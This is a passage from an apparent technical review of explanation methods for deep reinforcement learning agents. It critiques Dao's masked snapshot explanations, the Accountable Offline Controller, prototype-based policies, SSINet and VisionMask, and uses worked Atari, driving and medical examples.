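Weitkamp and colleagues took gradients at the last convolutional layer, but Dao takes them at the first because its output retains relevant information from the input. This should help with small objects such as the ball, although a first layer typically detects edges and other simple patterns, and its output shows little about how the network uses them later. A working program must also combine the first layer's many channels into one map and match that map to the size of the frame, but the formulas omit both steps.

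After the rescaling, the lowest possible score is 0, so the mask keeps everything at τ = 0, and the results for that setting show the method without masking. The rescaling also means that a region with no effect on the action can score above 0 if another region makes the action less likely, because that other region then gets the 0.

### One Breakout frame through the pipeline

In Breakout, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at rows of bricks. It earns a point when the ball destroys a brick and loses one of its five lives when it misses the ball. Suppose the ball is falling to the left of the paddle, the agent chooses "left" and the critic estimates V = 5. The table gives invented values of g for four parts of the frame.

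| Part of the frame | g | After rescaling | Highest tested τ at which it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Ball | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Empty background | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Bricks | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

At τ = 0.2, the mask removes the bricks but keeps the background, even though the background has no effect on the action. At 0.4 and 0.6, it leaves only the ball and the paddle, as a person would expect. At 0.8, it removes the ball too. Real frames may have quite different gradients, but the example shows why raising the threshold doesn't necessarily bring the mask closer to what a person would call relevant.

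With τ at 0.6, the network receives an image that is black except for a ball and a paddle, and turns it into a latent vector. That vector, paired with the value 5, becomes a candidate for the relevance vector machine. If a second frame has the ball and paddle in the same places but most of the bricks gone, the two masked images are identical and so are their latent vectors, so only one is needed in the model. A viewer sees one picture of the ball falling to the left of the paddle instead of dozens that differ only in their bricks. Dao intends this, and describes it as mapping different images to one representation when they share a skill.

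The model has to predict one value for both frames, even though their values may differ. If the critic gives the second frame V = 2, because fewer bricks are left to hit, the best prediction is 3.5, which is off by 1.5 for each frame. Merging frames to shorten the list therefore makes the predicted values less accurate.

### Counts and errors at five thresholds

Dao tested five thresholds on Breakout and Pong. The error in the table is the root mean squared difference between the model's values and the network's.

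| τ | Breakout snapshots | Breakout error | Pong snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 414 | 0.0 | 357 |
| 0.2 | 152 | 1.30 | 65 |
| 0.4 | 128 | 1.39 | 82 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 1.56 | 86 |
| 0.8 | 124 | 1.82 | 78 |

For Pong, Dao plots the errors without stating them, and attributes their being lower than Breakout's to the smaller scale of Pong's values. (The captions of one figure give 412 and 150 for Breakout's first two counts, where the text has 414 and 152.)

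Most of the reduction comes from turning the mask on. Raising τ from 0 to 0.2 removes 63% of the snapshots in Breakout and 82% in Pong. After that the counts go up and down. Pong's smallest set is at τ = 0.2, although Dao describes a decreasing trend. In Breakout, going from 0.2 to 0.8 removes another 28 frames, or 18%, while the error grows by 40%. The chapter reports no repeated runs, so the difference between counts such as 128 and 150 could be due to chance.

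Dao also compares the Pong counts with the 764 snapshots of DRL-Monitor and calls the reduction drastic. Even the count without a mask, 357, is less than half of 764. But Dao and colleagues had used a Double DQN agent, Q-values and a radial basis function in 2018, so the agent, the target and the kernel all differ between the two methods. Dao could have isolated the effect of dropping the action by using a single DQN agent and taking its highest Q-value in each frame as the state value. The same kernel could then have been used to fit both the Q-values and the state values.

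The two totals also count different things. DRL-Monitor's store grew throughout training, and only 221 of its 764 frames were still active at the end, fewer than the 357 that the unmasked 2021 method keeps. Dao doesn't report how many of those 357 have negligible weights, so the numbers of active frames can't be compared. The masked sets of 65 to 86 frames are smaller than either total, which makes them the more convincing result.

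### Frames kept, added and dropped

To show what the higher threshold does to the content of the explanation, Dao compares the Breakout snapshots at τ = 0.6 and τ = 0.8 and presents nine of them:

- Three frames stayed. In one, the agent steers the ball at one of the few bricks left at the top. In another it catches the ball and saves a life, and the third shows a "trick shot" that brings a long run of points.
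- Three frames were new at 0.8. They show a missed ball that costs a life, a shot at the final brick (after which the wall resets), and another trick shot that clears nearly all the bricks.
- Three frames disappeared. They show another attempt at the final brick, another trick shot and an ordinary catch.

Dao interprets the remaining frames as tricks the agent has to remember to score well, and concludes that the core skills remain when the threshold is raised. Dao also argues that nothing is lost with the frames that disappeared, because each has a counterpart in the new set. Dao names the counterparts, so readers can compare the pictures.

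Dao discusses only three of the at least 29 frames that must have dropped out, given that the set shrank from 150 frames to 124 while gaining at least three. Measuring the distance from each dropped frame's latent vector to the nearest retained one could have shown whether the others also had counterparts. The exchange of one final-brick frame for another also suggests that the choice between similar frames is partly arbitrary, as it was in DRL-Monitor, so the example a viewer sees may depend more on the threshold than on the agent.

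Another problem is that several of these readings depend on the bricks. "Going for the final brick" makes sense only if the final brick was still there after masking. The mask keeps regions that made the current action more likely, and these may not include a distant brick. Dao doesn't discuss which parts of these nine frames survived. If the bricks were masked out, the description would rely on something the reader can see but that wasn't in the fitted model's input.

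Calling a frame a skill also goes beyond what a single frame can show. A trick shot takes many steps, including the ball's path after it leaves the paddle. Establishing that the agent has learned one would require letting it play on from that frame and similar ones to see whether it repeats the shot. The chapter does not report such a test.

Dao also plots the Breakout states and snapshots at six stages of training using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a flat map and tries to keep similar ones close together. As the agent's experience widened, the number of snapshots rose slowly, and they covered the map fairly evenly. The rising count is informative, but t-SNE maps can be unreliable. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) mapped nearly 25,000 states from another game. The layout changed drastically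 when they halved the number of states, and it changed again with a different random seed. Each of Dao's six maps contains a different collection of states, so some of the apparent expansion may come from t-SNE.

### An explanation of the critic

The 2021 snapshots reproduce the critic's forecasts, not the actor's choices. The chosen action affects only which pixels the mask keeps, because the relevance vector machine receives just the latent vector and the value.

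The method therefore can't explain why the agent preferred one action to another. In the Breakout example, V is 5 before the agent moves, whether the actor favours "left" or "right". The snapshots and their weights can show how the model arrives at a value near 5 rather than 2. DRL-Monitor could have produced a separate estimate for each action, but its successor produces no estimate to compare with the agent's choice.

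V plays no part in computing the agent's action, so explaining V does not explain why the paddle moved left. The switch to V might still be defended on principle. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that matching an agent's actions cannot truly interpret it, since the objective in training is reward and not any particular action. That is a fair point about how the agent came to behave as it does, and the critic's estimates did help to shape the actor. The difference between explaining V and explaining the action matters most when the agent fails. The critic may correctly predict a lost life while the actor picks the wrong move, and the snapshots would then explain the prediction but not the mistake.

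The mask also doesn't match the target. Dao's mask keeps what influenced the actor, but the relevance vector machine has to recover the critic's value from it. Greydanus and colleagues found that the regions most salient to the actor generally differ from those most salient to the critic, so some error is to be expected even if the mask works perfectly. Dao attributes the errors to the masked inputs being so similar, which is consistent with this mismatch. Frames with different walls of bricks can look alike after masking because the bricks didn't favour the action, but the critic may have relied on them.

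The method could address the actor with little extra work. In a standard PPO network, the actor's raw scores are linear in the latent vector, as V is, so the relevance vector machine could fit those scores instead, with a separate weight for each snapshot and action. Dao could then count how often the action with the highest fitted score matches the agent's preferred action. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already used this kind of test, judging explanations of Atari agents by how well they reconstruct the agent's action. It also sought to explain why the agent chose that action over the others.

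### Why the error is zero without a mask

The error of 0.0 at τ = 0 looks like the best result in the table, but it follows almost directly from the choice of kernel. The critic is a linear function of the latent vector:

V(s) = vᵀz + b

Here v is the list of weights that the network learned for its value output, and b is a constant. With a linear kernel, the snapshot model is

w₁z₁ᵀz + w₂z₂ᵀz + … = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)ᵀz

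The bracket is a fixed list of numbers, so this is also a linear function of z. It equals the critic, apart from b, whenever the weighted latent vectors of the snapshots add up to v, and a constant term in the model can supply b. The models available to the relevance vector machine therefore include an exact copy of the critic it is trained to imitate.

Many different sets of snapshots can provide that copy. Suppose the latent vector has only two numbers, with v = (2, 3) and b = 0. Two frames with latent vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) reproduce the critic with weights of −1 and 3, because −1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (2, 3). Two other frames, with vectors (2, 1) and (0, 1), reproduce it with weights of 1 and 2. For a new frame at (3, 2), the critic's value is 12, and both pairs give 12. The pairs also agree for every other frame, so neither is better supported as the agent's evidence, whatever the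 four frames show.

The same holds for longer latent vectors. If z contains d numbers, any d frames with linearly independent latent vectors (none of them a weighted sum of the others) are enough to copy the critic exactly. Zero error is therefore no evidence that the 414 Breakout frames are important moments. Their number may reflect how many independent directions the latent vectors occupy more than how many skills the agent has.

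This is an inference from the formulas, since Dao doesn't state the length of the latent vector in these experiments. The DQN agents in other chapters of the thesis used 256 numbers, and Zhang and colleagues give 512 for the original DQN on Atari. The unmasked counts of 414 and 357 fall between the two. If the vector had 512 numbers, the frames may have occupied fewer than 512 directions, or the fit may have reached its tolerance before using them all. If it had 256, the relevance vector machine kept more frames than an exact copy requires, possibly because its rule for admitting examples is lenient.

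Two calculations would test this inference. The first counts the independent directions among the latent vectors and compares the result with the number of snapshots. The second draws 414 Breakout frames at random and refits their weights. If the random frames also reach an error close to zero, as the algebra suggests they should when they span the space, selecting frames by relevance has added little.

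The linear kernel also measures the similarity between a snapshot and the current frame differently. A radial basis function peaks when two latent vectors are identical, but the linear kernel takes their dot product, which can be larger for longer vectors. The vector (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself and 5 with (5, 5), so a frame can match another frame better than it matches itself. A snapshot can also affect estimates throughout the game, including in situations that look nothing like it. This makes it harder to treat snapshots as precedents for the current situation, which was the appeal of showing stored frames.

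### What the masked errors measure

The algebra also helps explain the masked results. If Dao had compared the model with the network's value for the masked frame, that value would have been a linear function of the masked frame's latent vector, and an error near zero would again have been possible. The errors of 1.30 and more suggest that the target was the network's value for the original frame. If so, they largely measure the loss of information that the critic uses to estimate value.

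All four masked Breakout errors are 13 to 18 times the stated limit of 0.1. By Dao's rule, none of these fits converged, and presumably each ran to the cap of 2,000 steps. The counts of 152, 128, 150 and 124 would then be the sizes of the sets when the algorithm stopped, which might be one reason they don't fall steadily.

Each reward in this Breakout setup is 1 point, so even the smallest masked error is larger than an immediate reward. Whether that error is large overall depends on how widely the values vary, which Dao doesn't report. If their standard deviation were 2, an error of 1.82 would leave 83% of the variance unexplained, and the snapshots would be nearly useless as a model of the critic. If it were 6, the same error would leave only 9% unexplained. Unlike DRL-Monitor's filter, the fixed limit of 0.1 doesn't take this spread into account, and the algorithm records its snapshots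 even when the fit doesn't meet the limit.

Masked frames may be unlike anything in the agent's training, but in Breakout they can also look like ordinary game frames. The mask turns whatever it removes black, the same color as the game's background, so a masked brick looks like one the ball has destroyed. The network may respond to the masked image as if it came from later in the game, with fewer points left to win, and its latent vector would then represent a situation that never occurred.

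### What the smaller sets are good for

Despite these problems, the masked method does reduce the time needed to review the frames. At half a minute per frame, 764 snapshots take more than six hours, while Pong's 65 take about half an hour. A person could look at all 65, whereas the 2018 paper picked out three frames at each stage. The method also leaves the agent unchanged, can follow it through training and, according to Dao, works with other learning methods that estimate values. The mask could also help a viewer by marking where to look in a stored frame.

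The smaller sets are best treated as a catalogue of varied situations from the agent's experience, which someone could browse for surprising behaviour to investigate by other means. It is unknown whether people learn more from 124 frames chosen this way than from 124 chosen at random. The chapter covers two games and has no user study.

More than a hundred frames is still a lot, so Dao proposes two further steps. Related snapshots could be grouped automatically, so that people could study a few groups instead of many single frames and perhaps learn why the agent treats certain situations alike. Researchers could also look for kernels that describe similarity better, possibly designed for a particular domain. Finding better kernels seems more urgent, since grouping requires a measure of similarity that people can understand.

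The same group does not seem to have followed up on either idea. Lee's list of *Publications*, which runs to 2025, includes the 2021 paper but no later one on snapshot explanations. There also appears to be no independent replication.

Zhang and colleagues worked separately on grouping states automatically. They add a module to the agent that compresses each latent vector to two numbers and is trained to preserve the relative distances between states. The module then assigns each state to the nearest of a set of learned cluster centres. Training the module alongside the agent seems to matter. When they mapped the states with t-SNE, an ordinary PPO agent showed no clear clusters, while the agent trained with the module showed many distinct ones. Snapshots from an agent like Dao's might therefore be difficult to group, because they may not form clear clusters.

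*Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, by Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, uses games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically. In Atari games the scenery stays fixed, so frames may group together because their pixels match. The paper lists this among the limitations of earlier work, and it would also apply to groups of Breakout or Pong snapshots.

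Fifteen people then watched clips sorted by cluster and rated three statements about how interpretable they were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person rated two of three games. The average was above 4 for every statement in every game, except for two of the statements about Fruitbot. These ratings show that the groups were plausible, meaning that they made sense to people. The design also offers a possible link to the agent's behaviour that the snapshots lack, because the policy receives the cluster's code as part of its input, so the grouping can affect the action. However, the agent has to train with the module from the start, so the method can't be applied to an agent already trained without it.

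## Decisions built from recorded examples: the Accountable Offline Controller

Zhang and colleagues let a grouping of states feed into the policy. *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) goes further with the Accountable Offline Controller (AOC), which cannot act without its examples. AOC values each possible action by averaging the outcomes of a few recorded decisions, then takes the action with the best average. DRL-Monitor, by contrast, selects its snapshots to imitate a network that would play the same without them.

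The controller is "offline", meaning that it learns from a fixed log and can't try anything out, which suits medicine. Sun and colleagues call a decision "accountable" if there is a basis that supports it. In their example, a tumour patient's treatment should be based on earlier patients with similar conditions who did well on the same medication.

### From the log to an action

Each entry in the log, called the decision corpus, holds an observation, the action someone took, the history up to that point and a number v that measures how well things went afterwards. In simple tasks, v is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed.

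AOC averages latent vectors rather than raw entries, because histories differ in length and the average of two situations need not lead to the average of their outcomes. A network b turns an observation o, an action a and a history h into a latent vector, and a linear function l predicts v from this vector. Training minimises the average of (v − l(b(o, a, h)))². Because l is linear, mixing 30% of one case's vector with 70% of another's mixes their predictions in the same proportions.

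To choose an action, the controller draws candidates at random, typically 100, and computes a latent vector z for each one in the current situation. It then looks for corpus examples that reproduce this vector as a mixture:

z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … , where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

The vectors that a set of examples can reproduce in this way form its convex hull. For three examples in two dimensions, the hull is a triangle. If the latent vector has d numbers, d + 1 examples are enough to reproduce any vector that the whole corpus can. Many sets may reproduce the same vector, and AOC uses the one with the smallest hull. An exact search of the whole corpus would take too long, so the program searches only the 2(d + 1) nearest neighbours of z. The candidate's estimated value is the weighted sum of the recorded outcomes, w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + ….

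When no mixture reproduces z, the controller uses the closest point in the hull. The distance to that point, called the corpus residual, measures how far the candidate lies outside recorded experience. Sun and colleagues prove that moving to the closest point changes the network's prediction by at most the residual times a constant. The network's prediction may still be wrong about the real outcome.

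The controller discards candidates with large residuals before it compares values. The published formula sets a fixed limit on the residual, but the implementation keeps a fixed share of the candidates, usually the better-supported half. Some candidates therefore always remain, even when the corpus supports none of them well.

A separate alarm could detect that case. In a simulated walking task, Sun and colleagues added random noise to the actions after 500 steps. The residual stayed close to zero during steady walking, then rose sharply as the reward fell.

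The weights must be non-negative. The definition of the hull includes this constraint, but the printed formula for fitting the weights omits it. Without it, almost any d + 1 examples could reproduce every possible vector, so the residual would be zero everywhere and the filter would have no differences to act on.

### Three patients and three doses

Suppose the corpus contains three patients and the latent vector has two numbers. Patient A is at (0, 0) with an outcome of 2, B is at (4, 0) with an outcome of 10, and C is at (0, 4) with an outcome of 6. A new patient could receive a low, medium or high dose of a drug.

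| Dose | Latent vector | Weights on A, B and C | Residual | Estimated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 5 |
| Medium | (2, 1) | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0 | 7 |
| High | (4, 4) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.83 | 8 |

The estimate for the medium dose is 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 7. The high dose lies outside the triangle, so the controller uses the estimate at the nearest point, (2, 2), which is 8. If the filter keeps only the two best-supported candidates, it removes the high dose and the patient receives the medium dose.

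A doctor can see that half of the estimate's weight comes from patient B and ask whether B is a fair comparison. With the latent vectors fixed, the low dose would have a higher estimate than the medium dose only if B's outcome had been below 2.

### What the weights guarantee

The weights are faithful by construction because AOC computes its estimates from them, so there is no surrogate whose fidelity to the agent must be measured. A complete account of the choice needs more than one set of examples, however, because it must also cover the rejected candidates. There may be 99 of these, each with its own mixture and residual.

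A neural network computes the latent vectors used to judge which cases are similar, and this computation is as hard to interpret as any other network's. The network is trained only to predict outcomes accurately, so it may place two patients with different illnesses but similar prospects close together.

The examples also affect the estimate less than their weights suggest. If the corpus gains patient D at (1, 1) with an outcome of 5 and patient E at (3, 1) with an outcome of 9, giving each a weight of one half reproduces the medium dose's vector exactly. The estimate is again 7. The examples are interchangeable here, as the snapshots were under Dao's linear kernel, because all five outcomes fit one linear function. In real data, the choice of examples affects the estimate only to the extent that recorded outcomes differ from the network's predictions.

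A patient's record could therefore carry half the weight in an explanation, yet the controller might make the same decision without it. One could measure this by deleting the examples behind each decision, repeating the search and counting how often the action changes. Sun and colleagues do not report such a test.

They do come close to one in a maze. The log held 250 routes from each of four agents, none of which had travelled the whole way from the controller's start to its goal. The controller combined them, relying on two of the agents early on and on the other two later. Sun and colleagues then changed how often one agent's routes appeared in the log:

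- With the original log, 42 of 100 runs passed through the upper gate, which that agent had used, and 50 through the lower one.
- With a quarter of its routes, 17 passed through the upper gate and 75 through the lower.
- With every route repeated four times, 76 passed through the upper gate.

The examples clearly influence the behaviour. But copying an example does not change a convex hull, so the last result probably comes from the shortcut in the search, where copies displace other cases from the list of nearest neighbours. An explanation that lists examples and weights would not show this.

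### Results on control tasks and hospital records

In the main test, the controller had to swing up a pendulum and balance it. The motor worked normally in half of the log and pushed the opposite way in the other half, so the controller had to work out from the history whether the motor was reversed. The table gives average scores over eight runs, where higher is better.

| Method | 100,000 steps | 300,000 steps | 600,000 steps |
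|---|---|---|---|
| AOC | −1.39 | −1.25 | −0.60 |
| Planning with a learned model | −1.50 | −1.34 | −1.41 |
| Q-learning | −4.10 | −11.95 | −15.27 |
| Imitation of the logged actions | −422.77 | −225.32 | −126.74 |
| Single nearest neighbour | −557.07 | −690.49 | −512.71 |
| Several nearest neighbours | −849.45 | −670.51 | −645.72 |

AOC far outperforms the other methods that decide from examples. Its lead over planning is convincing only with the largest log, since its scores with the smallest log varied by ±1.39. Q-learning performed worse with more data because its training was unstable, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

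Performance depends heavily on the residual filter. The score was −1.25 when the filter kept half of the candidates and −853.29 when it kept all of them. The number of examples also matters. With at most 10 available for the mixture, the score was −510.39, compared with −1.25 for 20. Using fewer examples to shorten the explanation can therefore make the controller stop working.

In a lunar landing task, AOC matched Q-learning with a million logged steps (253.71 against 254.55). With 100,000 and 200,000 steps, it scored below the log's average, which weakens the claim that the method suits small datasets.

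The healthcare test used records of more than 6,000 patients on a general ward in California, each with 8 fixed measurements and 35 that changed over time. The decision was whether to use an oxygen therapy device. The records contain no rewards, so a variant of AOC imitates the clinicians. It represents a patient as a weighted mixture of earlier patients and applies the same weights to the clinicians' decisions for those patients.

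Sun and colleagues compared this variant with a linear model, a neural network and nearest neighbours. They plot the accuracies on held-out patients but don't give the figures, and report that the variant performed about as well as the neural network. Accuracy here means agreement with what the clinicians did, so it doesn't measure whether patients would have fared better under the variant's decisions. The accuracies are also hard to judge without knowing how many patients received oxygen, because always guessing the more common decision might score well.

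A more distinctive benefit of AOC is that its examples can show when a decision is borderline. An unusual patient's nearest neighbours may all have had the same treatment, which makes the decision look safe. AOC's examples have to surround the patient, so they may include patients who had a different treatment. The paper illustrates this with plots, but no doctors tried the method.

### Learned keys and the problem of shallow features

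An earlier design also built the evidence into the decision. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2018) gave a Q-network 20 "keys" for each action, each with a fixed value between −25 and 25. The network compares the latent vector of the current frames with the keys and turns the similarities into weights that sum to 1. Q(s, a) is the weighted sum of the values.

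The weights are exact, as in AOC, but the keys are learned vectors that match no recorded frame. Annasamy and Sycara trained a second network and used it to draw a picture for each key, then checked how often comparing the screen with these pictures gave the same action as the agent. In MsPacman, it did so at most about 31% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice. The pictures explain only a small part of what the agent does, perhaps because the drawing network had not seen the keys in training.

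The pictures showed yellow blobs in many places, which suggested that the agent might have memorised Pacman's positions. Annasamy and Sycara added an extra pellet beside a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent repeated its old strategy and failed to clear them. They concluded that the network's features were shallow and that it had overfitted to the trajectories it had seen. We can't tell from a few handmade cases how common such failures are.

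The same weakness could affect AOC without triggering its alarm. If the latent vector does not encode the extra pellet, the situation looks identical to a recorded one and the residual stays at zero. The controller would then present well-matched examples for a decision that does not account for the pellet, the only thing that has changed.

### Explaining an agent that already exists

AOC builds its decisions from examples, so using it means replacing the agent. Sun and colleagues suggest avoiding this by using AOC as a "post-hoc interpreter" for an existing policy. In the walking task, AOC failed when its candidate actions were drawn at random, scoring −90.44, so a policy trained to imitate the log proposed the candidates instead. The combination scored 276.98, compared with 208.72 for the imitating policy alone. Both scores varied widely, but if the improvement is real, the combination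 chooses different actions from the policy it is supposed to explain. Its examples explain how it chose among the proposed actions, but not why the policy proposed them.

Prototype-based policies keep more of the original agent. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny et al., 2023) wraps a trained network in a layer that scores each action by how similar the current state is to a set of prototypes. People select these prototypes as examples of typical situations. *ProtoX* uses prototypes to describe a black-box agent from outside. It groups the agent's behaviour into scenarios and represents each one with a typical state.

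The strongest recent result for policies of this kind comes from a method that removes the manual selection. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) record a trained agent's latent vectors, group them by action and keep one real state per action as its prototype. In six environments, the wrapped agents scored about as well as the originals or better. In a car racing game, for example, the wrapped agent scored 220.91 and the original 219.56. When the prototypes were instead cluster centres from k-means, a standard grouping method, the score in that game was −1.56, so the choice of prototypes mattered a great deal.

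In Pong, the wrapped agent scored 14.96 and the original 12.07. The wrapped agent plays better, but also differently, so the prototypes explain it rather than the original. Vamshi and Yang also showed driving scenes to two groups of 25 people. The group with prototypes judged more accurately when the car would fail on unfamiliar roads. The other group received only a text with no explanation, so any set of example pictures might have helped as much.

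Robotics researchers have also gone back to plain retrieval. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) describes a robot controller that needs no training of its own and combines the actions of the nearest matches among about 137,000 stored entries. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) adds a network that adapts each neighbour's action to the current state. The retrieved examples then explain the decision less directly, because the network can change their actions.

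Replaying an existing agent's training can establish whether an experience mattered. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) did this in *D'BEAST* for a simulated driving agent that stores its Q-values in a table. They repeated the logged updates but left out selected bad experiences, such as running off the road, or only the penalties for them. In 46 of 47 decisions, changing a small group of experiences (median size one) made the agent switch to the action of a version of it that went on to fail. In one case, the agent steered left and braked at a junction. When they left out one road departure from training episode 435, it preferred to accelerate straight ahead.

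This is the deletion test that AOC lacks, but the replay keeps the rest of the log fixed, so it does not account for how the agent might have explored differently. The test also relies on the table, where each update changes a single entry. In a deep network, one update can change the values of many situations at once, and repeating the training for every group of experiences would take far more computation.

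## Learned masks over the current image: SSINet and VisionMask

A mask explains an action using the current image instead of stored examples. Dao (2021) computed masks from gradients, but mainly to shorten a list of stored frames. In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a second network, SSINet (self-supervised interpretable network), to produce a mask that is the whole explanation.

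### How SSINet learns what to keep

SSINet explains an agent that has finished training and whose weights stay fixed. Shi and colleagues recorded 50,000 of the agent's observations together with its actions. For each observation s, SSINet outputs a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Multiplying the two gives the masked image m × s. Pixels with a mask value of 1 stay as they were, and pixels with a value of 0 turn black. The agent then processes both images, and SSINet trains to minimise

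L = Σ ½‖π(m × s) − π(s)‖² + α‖m‖₁

The first term is the action error, which grows as the agent's output on the masked image differs more from its output on the full one. In the second term, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of all the mask's values, so the penalty grows as the mask keeps more of the image. A larger weight α penalizes each kept pixel more. The images need no labels because the agent's own actions serve as the targets.

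SSINet reuses the agent's feature-extraction layers and trains only a decoder, which turns the features into a full-size mask. According to Shi and colleagues, this speeds up training and reduces the risk of overfitting.

A mask that turns removed pixels black cannot hide an important feature that is already black. This happened in the game Tennis, and Shi and colleagues worked around it by adding a small value to every pixel before applying the mask.

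### How the penalty weight changes the explanation

Suppose an agent steers a car from a 100-pixel image, and SSINet must choose one of four masks. The steering error is the difference between the agent's steering on the masked image and its steering on the full image. The numbers are invented.

| Mask keeps | Pixels kept | Steering error | Loss at α = 0.0001 | Loss at α = 0.001 | Loss at α = 0.05 |
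|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 100 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 | 5.0000 |
| Middle and right lines | 12 | 0.02 | **0.0014** | 0.0122 | 0.6002 |
| Right line | 5 | 0.10 | 0.0055 | **0.0100** | 0.2550 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.60 | 0.1800 | 0.1800 | **0.1800** |

With α at 0, the mask that keeps the whole image has the lowest loss, and it explains nothing. At 0.0001 the best mask keeps both lines, at 0.001 it keeps only the right one, and at 0.05 it blacks out everything despite the resulting error. The agent is the same in every column, so whether the middle line counts as evidence depends on α as well as on the agent.

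Squaring the error penalizes small mistakes very little, which matters when an agent chooses between separate actions. If an agent gives "left" a probability of 0.51 and "right" 0.49, a mask that swaps the two adds only 0.0004 to the loss, even though it changes the agent's preferred action.

Shi and colleagues trained masks with several values of the penalty weight α and took the features that remained at the highest values to be the most important. On the road, the inner edges of the lane markings remained at higher values than the outer edges, and nearby lines at higher values than distant ones. This gives more information than a single mask, but the ranking also depends on size. Suppose an object of 50 pixels lowers the action error term by 0.05, or 0.001 per pixel, and one of 5 pixels lowers it by 0.01, or 0.002 per pixel. The smaller object stays in the mask at higher values of α even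 though it matters less to the action.

The penalty also measures the mask's total brightness rather than its area, so keeping 10 pixels at full strength is penalised as much as keeping 50 at one fifth. If the agent can still recognise a faint line, training can dim the line instead of removing it. A region that looks unimportant in the mask may then still be enough to determine the action.

### SSINet on Atari and in Duckietown

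In three Atari games, Shi and colleagues compared SSINet with gradient maps and the blur-based maps of Greydanus and colleagues. For each method, they trained policies that received only the pixels kept by that method's masks. The table gives the average score over five training runs.

| Game | SSINet | Blur-based maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755.42 | 1,741.10 | 819.92 |
| Seaquest | 2,356.67 | 1,830.00 | 836.00 |
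| Space Invaders | 740.45 | 562.92 | 297.73 |

SSINet's lead over the blur-based maps ranges from 29% in Seaquest to 58% in Enduro, so its masks keep more of what a player needs. But a policy trained on masked images can learn to use whatever is left in them. The scores show that the remaining pixels are enough to learn the game, but they don't establish that the original agent relied on those pixels.

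The driving tests used the original agent in Duckietown, a simulator in which a small car follows a road using a single camera. The agent sets the car's speed and steering angle. Shi and colleagues trained the agent on one map and tested it on ten that differed in scenery and road shape. On nine of the ten, the agent earned more reward with the masked image than with the full one, averaged over 15 episodes. They conclude that the masks keep the relevant information and filter out the rest.

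The improvement in driving is a problem for using the mask as an explanation. If hiding the scenery makes the agent drive better, the scenery must have been affecting its actions. An explanation of why the agent took a corner badly with the full image would have to include some of the pixels that the mask leaves out.

Shi and colleagues also use the masks to explain failures. On a left-hand corner bordered by grass and a lake, unlike anything on the training map, the mask drifted from the white edge line to the background, and the car got stuck. They call this "attention shift". Duckietown's *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Visual Policies*, a summary by the simulator's developers, presents the work as showing how such masks can help diagnose an agent's failures. However, SSINet seems to have learned from the same map as the agent, so the corner was new to SSINet too, and the mask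 itself could have been wrong. Painting over the grass and the lake and checking whether the agent then made the turn would help to settle whether the background had distracted the agent.

To measure the quality of the masks, Shi and colleagues marked the right edge line and the dashed centre line by hand as the "true" features. They trained masks with different penalty weights for one agent and related mask quality to the agent's reward. The share of the true features that a mask kept accounted for 27% to 55% of the variation in reward on four maps. The product of that share and the share of the background removed accounted for 50% to 76%. Masks that match human expectations therefore tend to help the agent drive, but they don't necessarily describe more accurately what the agent does with the full image.

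### VisionMask: a separate mask for each action

An SSINet mask covers the agent's output as a whole, so it can't separate evidence for the chosen action from evidence for the others. This matters because an agent often rates several actions almost equally. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024; published at IJCAI 2025) introduces VisionMask, which produces a mask for every available action to show why the agent took one instead of another.

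From each mask, VisionMask makes two images. One keeps the marked region and fills the rest with the game's background, and the other does the reverse. The frozen agent processes both kinds of image, and the training loss has three parts:

- The action part requires the chosen action to score higher than the other actions under its own mask. It also requires the chosen action to score higher under its own mask than under the masks for the other actions.
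- The remainder part requires the agent to be undecided when it sees only what a mask has removed, with every action equally probable.
- The area part keeps the average value of each mask close to a set limit, such as 0.1.

Suppose an agent chose "left" and gives these scores to the images that keep the marked regions:

| Mask | Score for "left" | Score for "right" | Score for "fire" |
|---|---|---|---|
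| For "left" | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| For "right" | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| For "fire" | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first requirement compares the scores in the top row. The chosen action's share is e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.84, and training pushes it towards 1. The second compares the scores in the "left" column, where the share is e³ / (e³ + e²·⁵ + e⁰) ≈ 0.60. This share is lower because the mask for "right" still contains much of what makes the agent go left. This second comparison, which SSINet's loss lacks, encourages VisionMask to remove shared evidence from the rival action's mask.

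The remainder part of the loss assumes that an agent without evidence is undecided, but a trained agent may have a default action. For example, a racing agent might accelerate whenever the road looks empty, and the loss would then stay high even if the mask had captured everything relevant.

The area part doesn't quite match its description either. Zuo and colleagues write that a mask for an unchosen action may be empty if necessary, but the published formula takes the absolute difference between the mask's average value and the limit, so it penalises masks that are too small as well as those that are too large.

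### VisionMask's scores against five other methods

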